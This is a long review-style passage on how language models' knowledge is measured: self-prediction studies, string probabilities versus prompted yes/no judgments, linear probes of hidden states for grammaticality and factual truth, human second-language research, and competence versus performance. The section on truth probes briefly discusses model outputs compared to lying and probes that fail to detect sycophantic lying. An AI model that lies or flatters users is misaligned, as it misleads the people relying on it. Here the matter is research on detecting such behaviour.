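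Naphade and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2's quick answers to the dilemmas with the choices it made after reasoning. The quick-answer probabilities were closer to its reasoned choices when they asked it to predict its eventual choice than when they simply asked it to choose. This could be because asking for a prediction produces a more careful answer, which wouldn't require the model to have access to its future behavior. In their analysis of another model, asking for a prediction appeared to spread attention over more of the dilemma.

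Training doesn't reliably make a model better than outsiders at predicting its own answers. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether a change to a prompt would change their answers. In one arithmetic problem, adding a misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models were given the original and edited prompts and predicted no change.

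Reinforcement learning made three open models better at predicting their own behavior. But a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behavior better than a trained Llama model did. Self-prediction had an advantage in one pair, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, on one task. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depends at least as much on general ability as on whether a model is predicting itself.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had 12 models predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Even when the models could see the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behavior at only 0.24. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves correlated better with a model's behavior, at 0.35, but that comparison favors the group because averaging removes noise. In a fairer comparison,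 a model's predictions correlated almost as well with other models' behavior (0.25) as with its own (0.27).

Reports about a model's knowledge can also succeed without privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reexamined a test of what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. Earlier researchers had used hidden states to measure whether the learned fact or the contradiction was stronger, and sorted the results into three classes. They then gave models labeled examples and asked them to classify new cases. Llama 3 70B classified the strength of the learned fact with 46% accuracy.

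Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", from before the model had processed them in context. The classifier reached 50%, so the model could have done as well from the names alone, without access to its internal conflict.

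## Hidden states as a third measure

String probabilities and prompted judgments both come from a model's output. With an open model, researchers can also examine the computations behind that output. They can test whether those computations distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, or true answers from false ones, more reliably than the output does.

### Reading a property from hidden states

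A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. This hidden state can reflect the token and everything before it. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

Only the final hidden state at a position determines the probabilities of the next token. The model multiplies each number in that state by a weight for the candidate token and adds the results to get the token's score. For a yes/no question, as Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, point out, the answer therefore depends on a single number:

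log P("Yes") − log P("No") = (w_Yes − w_No) · h

Here *h* is the final hidden state, *w* is each token's weights, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose *h* had only two numbers, one reflecting how common the words in a sentence are and the other reflecting whether the sentence is grammatical. If the weights for "Yes" and "No" differed only for the first number, the answer would not depend on grammaticality, even though the hidden state included that information.

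A probe is a simple classifier that learns its own weights for the hidden state. A common kind computes

P(grammatical) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Researchers fit *w* and *b* to labeled examples, without changing the language model, and then test the probe on new examples. The probe is called linear because it only weights the numbers and adds them up.

### A probe for grammaticality

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* describes a probe trained without linguists' example sentences. The researchers corrupted 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and books by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighboring tokens. Shuffling turned "It was jolly of you to make up your mind to come" into "It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come". Grammar benchmarks contain subtler errors, so a probe that detected only this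 kind of damage would do badly on them.

The researchers trained probes for six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using the hidden state at the end of each sentence. The probes generally worked best on middle layers. The table compares the probes with mean log probability on three English tests. CoLA is a set of single sentences labeled acceptable or unacceptable. Each range runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound of the six models' 95% confidence intervals.

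| Test | Mean log probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, pairs correct | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, pooled sentences (AUC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA (AUC) | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym (AUC) | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probe's advantage was clearest on BLiMP's pooled sentences and on CoLA, where probabilities can't be compared within matched pairs. On BLiMP pairs, the probe for OLMo 3 was barely more accurate than probability. The better method also depended on the grammatical rule. For words like "ever", the probes judged 80% to 91% of pairs correctly, compared with 67% to 72% for probability. Probability was more accurate for ellipsis, at 82% to 89% compared with 71% to 78% for the probes.

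The probes were also more accurate than the yes/no judgments that the same models gave after seeing a few worked examples. That comparison scored each judgment separately, so a bias toward "Yes" or "No" would have lowered the scores of the prompted judgments.

The researchers then applied the English probes to six other languages without further training. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Language | Probability, AUC | Probe, AUC | Probability, pairs | Probe, pairs |
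|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 | – | – |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 | 86% | 84% |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 | 62% | 75% |

On Dutch pairs, probability was more accurate than the probe in all four models tested, by 2 to 9 percentage points. The probe has less room to improve on probability when pairs are matched, and it probably loses some accuracy when moved from English to Dutch. Transfer from other languages was weaker. Probes for Llama 3.2 1B trained on one of the six other languages never had an AUC above 0.60 when tested on another.

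The grammar probes seem to respond more to grammar than to meaning. They did worse than probability on plausibility, where a probe that detected any kind of oddness would do well. Their scores also correlated only weakly or moderately with mean log probability, at 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP and 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA. A low correlation could mean that one measure is noisy, but noise would not make the probes more accurate.

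A second probe predicted mean log probability from the hidden states fairly well, explaining 51% to 68% of its variance at the end of the sentence. Adding log probability to the grammar probe's input did not consistently improve the probe's performance. These results suggest that a model's hidden states separate grammaticality from likelihood to some extent, which Katzir had argued a model can't do.

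### Did the probe create the distinction?

A probe learns from labels, so it may have learned the distinction itself instead of finding it in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing this with a control task, in which the labels are random and the probe can succeed only by learning them itself. They then calculate

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

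Suppose a complex probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, while a linear probe scores 96% and 70%. The linear probe's selectivity is 26 points, but the complex probe's is only 5, so the complex probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than more complex ones of similar accuracy at labeling words by part of speech.

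Jane Li and Najoung Kim used an even simpler probe in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. They subtracted the average hidden state of ungrammatical sentences from the average hidden state of grammatical ones. The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its hidden state points in the direction of this difference. A probe this simple has little capacity to learn a distinction that the hidden states don't already encode.

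They fitted the probe to linguists' example sentences and tested it on BLiMP in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The probe counted as successful on a paradigm only if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. It succeeded on 13% of BLiMP's 67 paradigms in the smallest model and 94% in the largest. On sentence pairs, probability did better than the probe by up to 13.4 points in small models, but the probe did better by up to 6.9 points in larger ones.

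A selective probe may still detect something that merely goes along with grammaticality, so Li and Kim ran further checks:

- **Position.** In "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", nothing is wrong until the verb. Probes fitted to the word before the error found no signal beyond noise.
- **Probability.** They fitted probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that tracked probability would have learned the wrong lesson, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.
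- **Plausibility.** Probes fitted to plausible sentences were only 1.1 points less accurate, on average, on sentences with implausible meanings.
- **Other properties.** Grammar probes succeeded in 56% of tests on other grammar datasets but in only 11% of tests on properties such as truth and plausibility. Removing the part of the signal shared with those properties made little difference, except in some small models.

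These checks make a purely accidental correlation unlikely, but in five of the strongest models, successful probes classified only about 67% of single English sentences correctly. The probes also don't show that the models use the distinction. To test that, researchers could change the hidden states along the direction the probe found and see whether the output changes.

### Probes for true answers

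Early work on truth found that probes of a model's hidden states were often slightly more accurate than the model's answers. For instance, when asked whether Sting is a police officer, a model might favor "yes" while the probe favored "no". Some researchers compared this mismatch to lying.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined this disagreement in two base models. Each model or probe chose between two answers, and the table gives the percentage of correct choices.

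| Test | GPT-2 XL, probabilities | GPT-2 XL, probe | GPT-J, probabilities | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General yes/no questions | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| Science questions | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| True and false claims | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

When the probe and the model disagreed, one of them was usually uncertain. Cases in which the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right were common only for the true and false claims. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration.

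Training also affects the comparison, because the probes learned from labeled examples while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its output was more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 points on claims, but 1.7 points less accurate on general questions. A probe's advantage over the original model's output may therefore come from training rather than from knowledge missing from that output.

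Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave hidden knowledge a precise definition. For each question, they compare every right answer with every wrong one:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states gives a significantly higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities.

The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated 1,000 randomly sampled answers per question, plus its most probable one, and another language model marked them right or wrong. The reference answer was missing for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

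One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. These are Gemma's scores.

| Answer | Right? | Answer probability | P("True") | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
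| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, which the definition counts as perfect knowledge. But it gives neither right answer a probability above 0.5, so someone who used it to judge answers one at a time would reject both.

The probe had a higher average K than all three output scores for every model and type of question. The average gap between the probe and the best output score, which was always the probability of "True", was 40%. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

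This is good evidence that those probabilities miss some information about facts. But Gekhman and colleagues tried only three output scores, so another score might capture that information, and another prompt might have narrowed the gap. The practical gain was small. Choosing among the generated answers with the probe gave 23.7% accuracy, versus 22.3% when choosing by answer probability.

Other studies found similar gaps. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), linear models trained on hidden states with a few dozen labeled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language models' written answers did. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to find the right option and another to find the option the model would choose. Both probes worked, and the first picked the right option more often than the model did.

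### How much is missing from the output?

Villuri and colleagues found that much apparently hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3 models whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises, which was true for half of the conclusions. The smallest model answered "YES" every time. The table compares its written answers with the difference between the log probabilities of "YES" and "NO", and with a probe tested on forms of argument absent from its training data.

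| Parameters | Written answers correct | "YES" against "NO", AUC | Probe, AUC | Correct after moving the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

The smallest model always gave "YES" a higher probability than "NO", but the margin was usually wider for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. Moving the cut-off between the two answers corrected most of the errors, and adding four worked examples to the prompt worked nearly as well. The largest model had a different problem, using neither word in 113 of its replies.

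A badly placed cut-off can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on how a score ranks the answers. The tasks also differ, since Gekhman and colleagues test whether a model can recall a fact, while Villuri and colleagues give it the premises. But Villuri and colleagues do show why a probe should be compared with output probabilities as well as written answers.

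They also found that the smallest model's probe still had an AUC of 0.817 without the premises, so the wording was often enough to identify a bad conclusion. When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe of the 4-billion-parameter model did (AUC 0.947 against 0.818). Many of the wrong conclusions were fragments.

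*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists other signals that probes can exploit, including cues in the question and accidental patterns in a dataset. A probe may also succeed by recognizing hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues do.

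Hidden states sometimes add little to what the prompt or output already reveals about whether an answer is correct. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), they improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding them to information from the output raised AUC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions. On a second task, where the output already predicted errors almost perfectly, the gains were 0.004 or less.

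Ashuach and colleagues controlled for clues in the question by training probes on other models' hidden states. On factual questions, probes trained on a model's own states did slightly better, and their advantage grew in the later layers, as one would expect if it came from recalling facts.

A probe can also learn a kind of truth that doesn't carry over to other kinds of data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for Llama 3.3 70B had AUCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lying. One probe trained on a different kind of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five types, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked well on each of them.

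## Implicit and explicit knowledge of language in people

People can use a language without being able to describe it, and researchers often compare this with the gap between a model's probabilities and its stated judgments. Implicit knowledge of language is what speakers use without stating it, while explicit knowledge is what they can report. Native speakers of English say "a big red bus" rather than "a red big bus", but few could give the rule that size comes before color. A learner may recite the rule that a verb needs "-s" with a subject like "he" or "she" and then say "Hiroshi live with his friend".

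On this analogy, string probability measures a model's implicit knowledge, and a prompted judgment measures its explicit knowledge. A model that judges sentences badly would be like the native speaker who can't explain the order of adjectives. Whether the analogy works depends on what people's judgments measure, and second-language researchers disagree about that.

### Using a rule and stating it

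Ellis (2005), in *Measuring Implicit and Explicit Knowledge of a Second Language*, reviewed earlier studies in which implicit and explicit knowledge seemed to differ. Green and Hecht gave 300 German students English sentences with grammatical errors. The students corrected 78% of the sentences but could state the correct rule for only 46%, although the university students among them could state it for 86%.

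Macrory and Stone found the reverse among British secondary-school students of French. The students understood fairly well how the perfect tense works. In a fill-in exercise they usually supplied an auxiliary verb, though not always the right one. When they spoke or wrote freely, they usually left the auxiliary out, except in set phrases with "j'ai" ("I have").

Both results are hard to interpret. A student may know a rule consciously but lack the words to explain it, so Green and Hecht may have measured the students' skill at explaining. Correcting errors without a time limit lets people apply rules consciously, so Ellis doubts that the correction exercise measured implicit knowledge at all.

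Thinking about the rules of a language can also help people use it more accurately. Guangwei Hu had 64 Chinese learners of English write quickly, then correct errors and state the rules for six structures, and then write again. They used the structures more accurately the second time. Hu acknowledged that this doesn't prove they applied the rules while writing.

The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith distinguished epilinguistic behavior, such as instantly recognizing that a sentence is ungrammatical, from metalinguistic behavior, which is explaining why. Children show epilinguistic behavior earlier and metalinguistic behavior only from about age five. In her scheme, a quick judgment about a sentence is a sign of intuitive knowledge, and only the explanation requires conscious knowledge.

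### Ellis's five tests

Language teachers and researchers have long argued over whether practice can turn a rule a learner has memorized into implicit knowledge. Some think it can, some think the two kinds of knowledge remain separate, and others think it can only under certain conditions, such as when the learner is ready for that rule. Ellis argued that settling the question required separate measures of the two kinds of knowledge, and set out to develop them.

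He gave five tests to 20 native speakers of English and 91 learners. The learners had studied English for ten years on average, and most were native speakers of Chinese. All the tests were designed around the same 17 grammatical structures, such as the past tense, question tags and relative clauses, though the storytelling test covered only some of them.

| Test | What people did | Native speakers | Learners |
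|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Heard a statement, said whether they agreed with it, then repeated it in correct English | 94% | 51% |
| Storytelling | Retold a story within three minutes | 99% | 72% |
| Timed judgment | Judged whether written sentences were grammatical, with 1.8 to 6.24 seconds for each | 80% | 54% |
| Untimed judgment | Judged the same sentences without a time limit | 96% | 82% |
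| Metalinguistic knowledge | Chose the rule that explained an error, and identified items such as finite verbs | 57% | 53% |

The native speakers used and, given time, judged English almost perfectly, but they did hardly better than the learners on the metalinguistic test. All of them were current or former university students and 15 had studied a foreign language, so lack of schooling can't explain this result. People who never went to school would probably find the test harder, since it depends on terms that schools teach.

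Ellis then used factor analysis to group the tests. If learners who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the method attributes both results to a shared factor. A test's loading on a factor measures how closely the two are related. For the untimed test, the analysis included only the ungrammatical sentences.

| Test | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.83 | 0.25 |
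| Storytelling | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Timed judgment | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Untimed judgment, ungrammatical sentences | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Metalinguistic knowledge | 0.16 | 0.90 |

Ellis interpreted the first factor as implicit knowledge and the second as explicit knowledge. The learners' own reports give this some support. For each untimed judgment, they said whether they used a rule or went by feel. Those who reported using rules more often tended to do better on the two tests in the second group (correlations of 0.32 and 0.37), but rule use had almost no relation to scores in the first group.

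He left out the grammatical sentences from the untimed test because scores on them correlated differently with other measures. Scores on the grammatical sentences correlated at 0.58 with imitation and 0.27 with metalinguistic knowledge, while scores on the ungrammatical sentences correlated at 0.38 and 0.63. Test-takers seemed to draw on different knowledge depending on whether a sentence was grammatical, even though the question and instructions were the same.

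He had predicted that learners would be less sure of a judgment when they used a rule, but they were generally more sure. A confident judgment therefore does not show that a learner is relying on implicit knowledge.

The statistics don't show what the factors are. Ellis chose a two-factor solution partly because he had designed the tests to measure two things, and the tests in the first group were also the ones with time pressure. The first factor might therefore partly reflect how well learners cope with speed. The learners' improvement from 54% to 82% without a time limit is also hard to interpret. They took the timed test first, so in the untimed test they were judging every sentence for the second time. The timed test had also counted any sentence they didn't answer in time as wrong.

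### What do judgment tests measure?

Gutiérrez (2013), in *The Construct Validity of Grammaticality Judgment Tests*, analyzed grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately in a timed and an untimed test, and the results for the two types differed in both tests. He concluded that people use implicit knowledge to judge grammatical sentences and explicit knowledge to judge ungrammatical ones, whether or not they are under time pressure.

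Another possible explanation is a bias toward one answer. A learner who answers "grammatical" whenever in doubt will do well on grammatical sentences and badly on ungrammatical ones, as models biased toward "yes" do. In Ellis's timed test, both learners and native speakers scored markedly higher on the grammatical sentences. If some learners have a stronger bias than others, their scores on the two kinds of sentences will diverge even if both scores depend on the same knowledge.

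Vafaee, Suzuki and Kachinske (2016), in *Validating Grammaticality Judgment Tests*, added two measures that don't require people to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. In self-paced reading, people press a key to see each new word. In word monitoring, they listen to a sentence and press a button when they hear a particular word. Someone with implicit knowledge of a rule should slow down just after a violation.

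When Vafaee and colleagues analyzed these measures together with judgment tests, neither a time limit nor sentence type made judgments a separate measure of implicit knowledge. They concluded that judgment tests are too coarse to measure implicit knowledge, and that different versions of the tests measure different levels of explicit knowledge.

Time limits may not isolate implicit knowledge as Ellis assumed, either. Maie and Godfroid (2021), in *Controlled and Automatic Processing in the Acceptability Judgment Task*, tracked people's eye movements as they judged sentences. Time pressure interfered with automatic as well as deliberate processing, so a short deadline can also hinder the use of implicit knowledge.

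The dispute is still open. In *The interface of explicit and implicit second-language knowledge* (2023), Kim and Godfroid counted a timed judgment test as a measure of implicit knowledge and an untimed one as a measure of explicit knowledge, much as Ellis had. Learners' reports about their knowledge don't settle the dispute, because they can contradict performance-based measures, as Maie and DeKeyser found in *Conflicting Evidence of Explicit and Implicit Knowledge from Objective and Subjective Measures* (2019).

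These studies mainly concern learners, many of whom have studied grammar in class. Linguists usually treat native speakers' judgments as evidence of implicit knowledge, because native speakers can make them without consciously knowing any rules. But even these judgments don't measure that knowledge directly. Carson Schütze argued in *The Empirical Base of Linguistics* (1996) that people have no access to grammaticality itself and can only report how a sentence strikes them, which also depends on factors such as memory, plausibility and the instructions they receive.

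### The analogy applied to models

When Hu and colleagues reanalyzed the 80 sentences that Dentella and colleagues had used, they drew on the observation that people can produce well-formed sentences without being able to state the rules. They trace the distinction between these two abilities to works including David Birdsong's *Metalinguistic Performance and Interlinguistic Competence* (1989). Song and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of knowledge, concluding that the knowledge models show in prompted judgments is real but distinct from the knowledge the models use to assign probabilities to text.

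The analogy is a useful warning against relying on one kind of test. Macrory and Stone's students would have seemed to know the French perfect tense if tested only with exercises, but not if tested only in conversation. The analogy also allows for a gap in either direction, so it can accommodate large models whose prompted judgments are better than their string probabilities. A learner who has studied grammar can likewise recognize a mistake in a sentence and still make it in speech.

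But Dentella and colleagues asked for judgments of sentences, not for rules. Ellis's native speakers judged sentences nearly perfectly and did poorly only on the metalinguistic test. Native speakers are much better at judging a sentence than at explaining the judgment, whereas many small models are much better at using a rule than at judging sentences by it. Native speakers' trouble with stating rules therefore can't explain why a model misjudges a sentence.

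The analogy also classifies the same task differently in people and models. Song and colleagues note that acceptability judgments can reveal people's implicit knowledge of linguistic rules. If a prompted judgment shows explicit knowledge in a model, then "Is this sentence acceptable?" measures implicit knowledge in a person and explicit knowledge in a model. One could defend this difference by arguing that a base model has learned only to continue text, so answering a question about a sentence is a further skill, but that argument is about task demands and doesn't require two kinds of knowledge.

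Ellis's tests suggest a more detailed comparison:

| Test for people | Closest test for a model | Extra time to think? | Asks about language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storytelling | String probability | No | No |
| Timed judgment | "Yes" or "No" as the first token of the answer | No | Yes |
| Untimed judgment | A verdict after written reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Metalinguistic knowledge | A statement of the rule | Yes | Yes |

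A model passes each token through the same number of layers, whether the next word is "cabinet" or "Yes", so it can't work through a rule in writing when it answers yes or no immediately. Asking for such an answer is most like giving a person the timed judgment test, which Ellis considers a measure of implicit knowledge and Vafaee and colleagues consider a measure of explicit knowledge. Even if models were just like people, it would therefore be unclear which kind of knowledge most prompted judgments in this field measure.

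Written reasoning and stated rules fit explicit knowledge better. The learners in Guangwei Hu's study did better after stating rules, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with its own explanations in experiments by Scheinberg and colleagues. However, both the learners and the model had other help at the same time.

### Is there a human string probability?

As Leivada and colleagues objected, people have no string probabilities that researchers can read, but Ellis's storytelling test comes close to one part of direct measurement. He counted how often a speaker supplied a particular form, such as a past-tense ending, in the places in each story that required it. This estimates how likely the speaker is to use the correct form, much as comparing P("are") with P("is") does for a model. But the test averages over many sentences, so it can't give the probability of any one of them.

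Reading times and eye movements vary with the sentence, and researchers can measure them without asking people to judge it. They may even reveal learning that doesn't show up in people's judgments. *Eye-movements Reveal Learning Inaccessible to Conscious Awareness* tested this by tracking adults' gaze as they learned artificial grammars. These measures are still only indirect evidence of what a person expects, since people may also slow down because they are tired or distracted.

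String probability also fits the definition of implicit knowledge imperfectly, because it depends on much more than grammar. The tuned version of Gemma 4 31B did far better on White and Arase's yes/no questions than by string probability. If string probability simply measured implicit knowledge, the model would resemble a student who has memorized the rules but can hardly use them. Such a student would speak badly, but modern chat models write fluent English, so the model's low string-probability score probably reflects a problem with the measure.

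### Where a model's verdicts could come from

People can gain explicit knowledge of their language by noticing a pattern in what they already say or by learning a rule from a teacher or a book. Models have plenty of material for learning rules, since text from the internet includes grammar lessons, style guides and linguistics papers with examples marked as good or bad. A model could learn from these that "He don't know" is incorrect without becoming any less likely to produce it. Seeing the sentence as a bad example might even make the model slightly more likely to produce it, because pretraining trains the model to predict every word of the page, including the examples.

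The evidence is consistent with this route but doesn't establish it. Learning linguists' verdicts could explain why the large models in Tang and Qu's study tended to agree with BLiMP's labels where most people did not. The first route would require a kind of introspection. Song and colleagues found no evidence of it, although their test could not rule it out.

Robert DeKeyser taught an artificial language to two groups of people, one with explicit rules and one without. For simple rules, the group with explicit instruction was better at producing the right forms in new contexts. To separate these two ways of learning in a language model, researchers could train it on text in an invented language, with no description of the grammar, and then ask it which new sentences are correct. If it answered well, it could not have learned to do so from explicit rules.

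## What a failed judgment shows

Researchers who find that a model judges sentences badly often conclude that it lacks some knowledge of language. Hu and Levy give the example of a 2023 paper by Dentella and others, which asked GPT-3 to judge unusual constructions and reported "a critical lack of understanding even of high-frequency words". To get from wrong answers to missing knowledge, an argument needs four premises:

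1. The answer is wrong.
2. The recorded answer reflects how the model treats the sentence, rather than how the researcher collected or scored the answer.
3. A model with the relevant knowledge would have answered correctly.
4. The model has only one body of such knowledge, so anything missing from its answers is missing altogether.

Researchers can check whether an answer is really wrong by asking speakers of the language, who have disagreed with several labels in this field. They can check the scoring by comparing P("Yes") for the two sentences of a pair, since a model with a general bias toward "Yes" may still rank them correctly. The other two premises are harder to test.

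### Would a model with the knowledge have answered correctly?

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, imagine a model that never saw the word "grammatical" in training. It would have learned as much about sentence structure as any other model, but it couldn't judge whether a sentence is grammatical when asked. So a model can fail at these judgments without lacking grammar. This explanation doesn't apply to current models, which have seen the word many times, but they may still do better with other questions. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a study in which GPT-3's ratings of sentences with causative verbs, on a five-point scale, closely matched those of adults.

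Linguists describe such failures using the distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky introduced in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance is how the speaker uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim", so this is an error of performance. An English speaker who can't understand a sentence in Mandarin lacks competence.

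*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, defines a machine's competence as its computational capacity to do a task correctly under ideal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf argue that three kinds of obstacle can make a competent model fail:

- **Task demands.** The test requires a further ability, such as making explicit judgments.
- **Limits on computation.** The model has to answer immediately, but would succeed if it could first write out some steps.
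- **Interference.** Another process in the model gets in the way. For example, researchers found that a small network had learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic, but memorized answers still spoiled its results on new problems until further training removed them.

Such a list could be used to excuse any failure, so Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability under test. People can still disagree about particular cases. When language models did worse at letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, one group of researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another group replied that the new puzzles required counting, which the models did badly. Researchers can test that reply by giving a model a counting tool and seeing whether it then solves the puzzles.

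A wrong answer is stronger evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested when a model with that knowledge would rarely give one. Suppose a model with the knowledge answers 95% of questions correctly, while a model without it guesses and gets 50% right. A wrong answer is then ten times as likely from the model without the knowledge (0.50 / 0.05). But if a difficult prompt lowers the first model's accuracy to 55%, the ratio is only 0.50 / 0.45, or about 1.1. Ten wrong answers in a row would then only about triple the odds that the knowledge is missing, assuming the errors are independent. Researchers could estimate a prompt's difficulty by trying it on very easy cases, such as an ordinary sentence and the same words in random order.

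### Can a model's performance differ from its competence?

Hu and Levy suggest that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models, string probabilities are the natural place to look for competence, and responses to prompts are performance. Katzir had argued earlier in 2023 that it does not apply to them. When people misread a sentence with several levels of center embedding, he blames their limited working memory, and they often succeed if they have more time. In his view, a language model's behavior "directly reflects" its competence, so when it fails, its competence is at fault. Hu and Levy take him to mean that the model's parameters and the preceding text completely determine the next-token probabilities, and that the model always computes them in the same way.

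A model with fixed parameters can answer one prompt correctly and another incorrectly, even when both test the same rule. Hu and Levy point out that examples in the prompt, or written reasoning before the answer, can correct a model's errors. Neither changes the model's parameters. If two examples correct the errors but are too few to have taught the rule, the model must already have had most of what it needed to answer correctly.

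Katzir also claimed that extra time is "of no use" to a language model. He had asked GPT-3.5 to think longer about a center-embedded sentence, and it apologized and repeated that the sentence made no sense. However, a model like GPT-3.5 gains extra computation only by writing more text before its answer, and here it wrote very little.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a better test of the claim, using Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal computation without writing anything. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and who needed larger jars because "the ____ were too big". With few repetitions it preferred "jars", and with more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". This is very much like a person succeeding with more time, although the sentence tests common sense rather than grammar.

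A network can have something like a limited working memory. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) found that an LSTM used a small group of units to store whether a subject was singular or plural until a distant verb. When an outer subject occupied those units, the network failed on an inner subject that was also far from its verb. The study concludes that the network lacks a recursive procedure, which is closer to Katzir's view, though one could also call the failure a limit on performance.

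A problem with Hu and Levy's proposal is that string probabilities are a kind of performance too, since they also depend on word frequency, style and the message. And in some large models, prompted judgments are more accurate than string probabilities. Performance can't consistently be better than the competence behind it, so string probabilities can't be all of those models' competence.

### Matching the test conditions

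Firestone takes his approach from psychologists who study infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they look longer at an object that seems to float, as if surprised. This suggests that they do know, and they may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught one chimpanzee sign language. He learned some signs but not the grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing ability than his failure to speak.

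Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the limitations of machines, or choosing a suitable task for each. In one example, image-recognition networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels and identified meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the same kinds of labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Firestone's advice to choose a suitable task for each also partly supports comparing people's judgments with models' probabilities, a comparison that Leivada and colleagues called a double standard.

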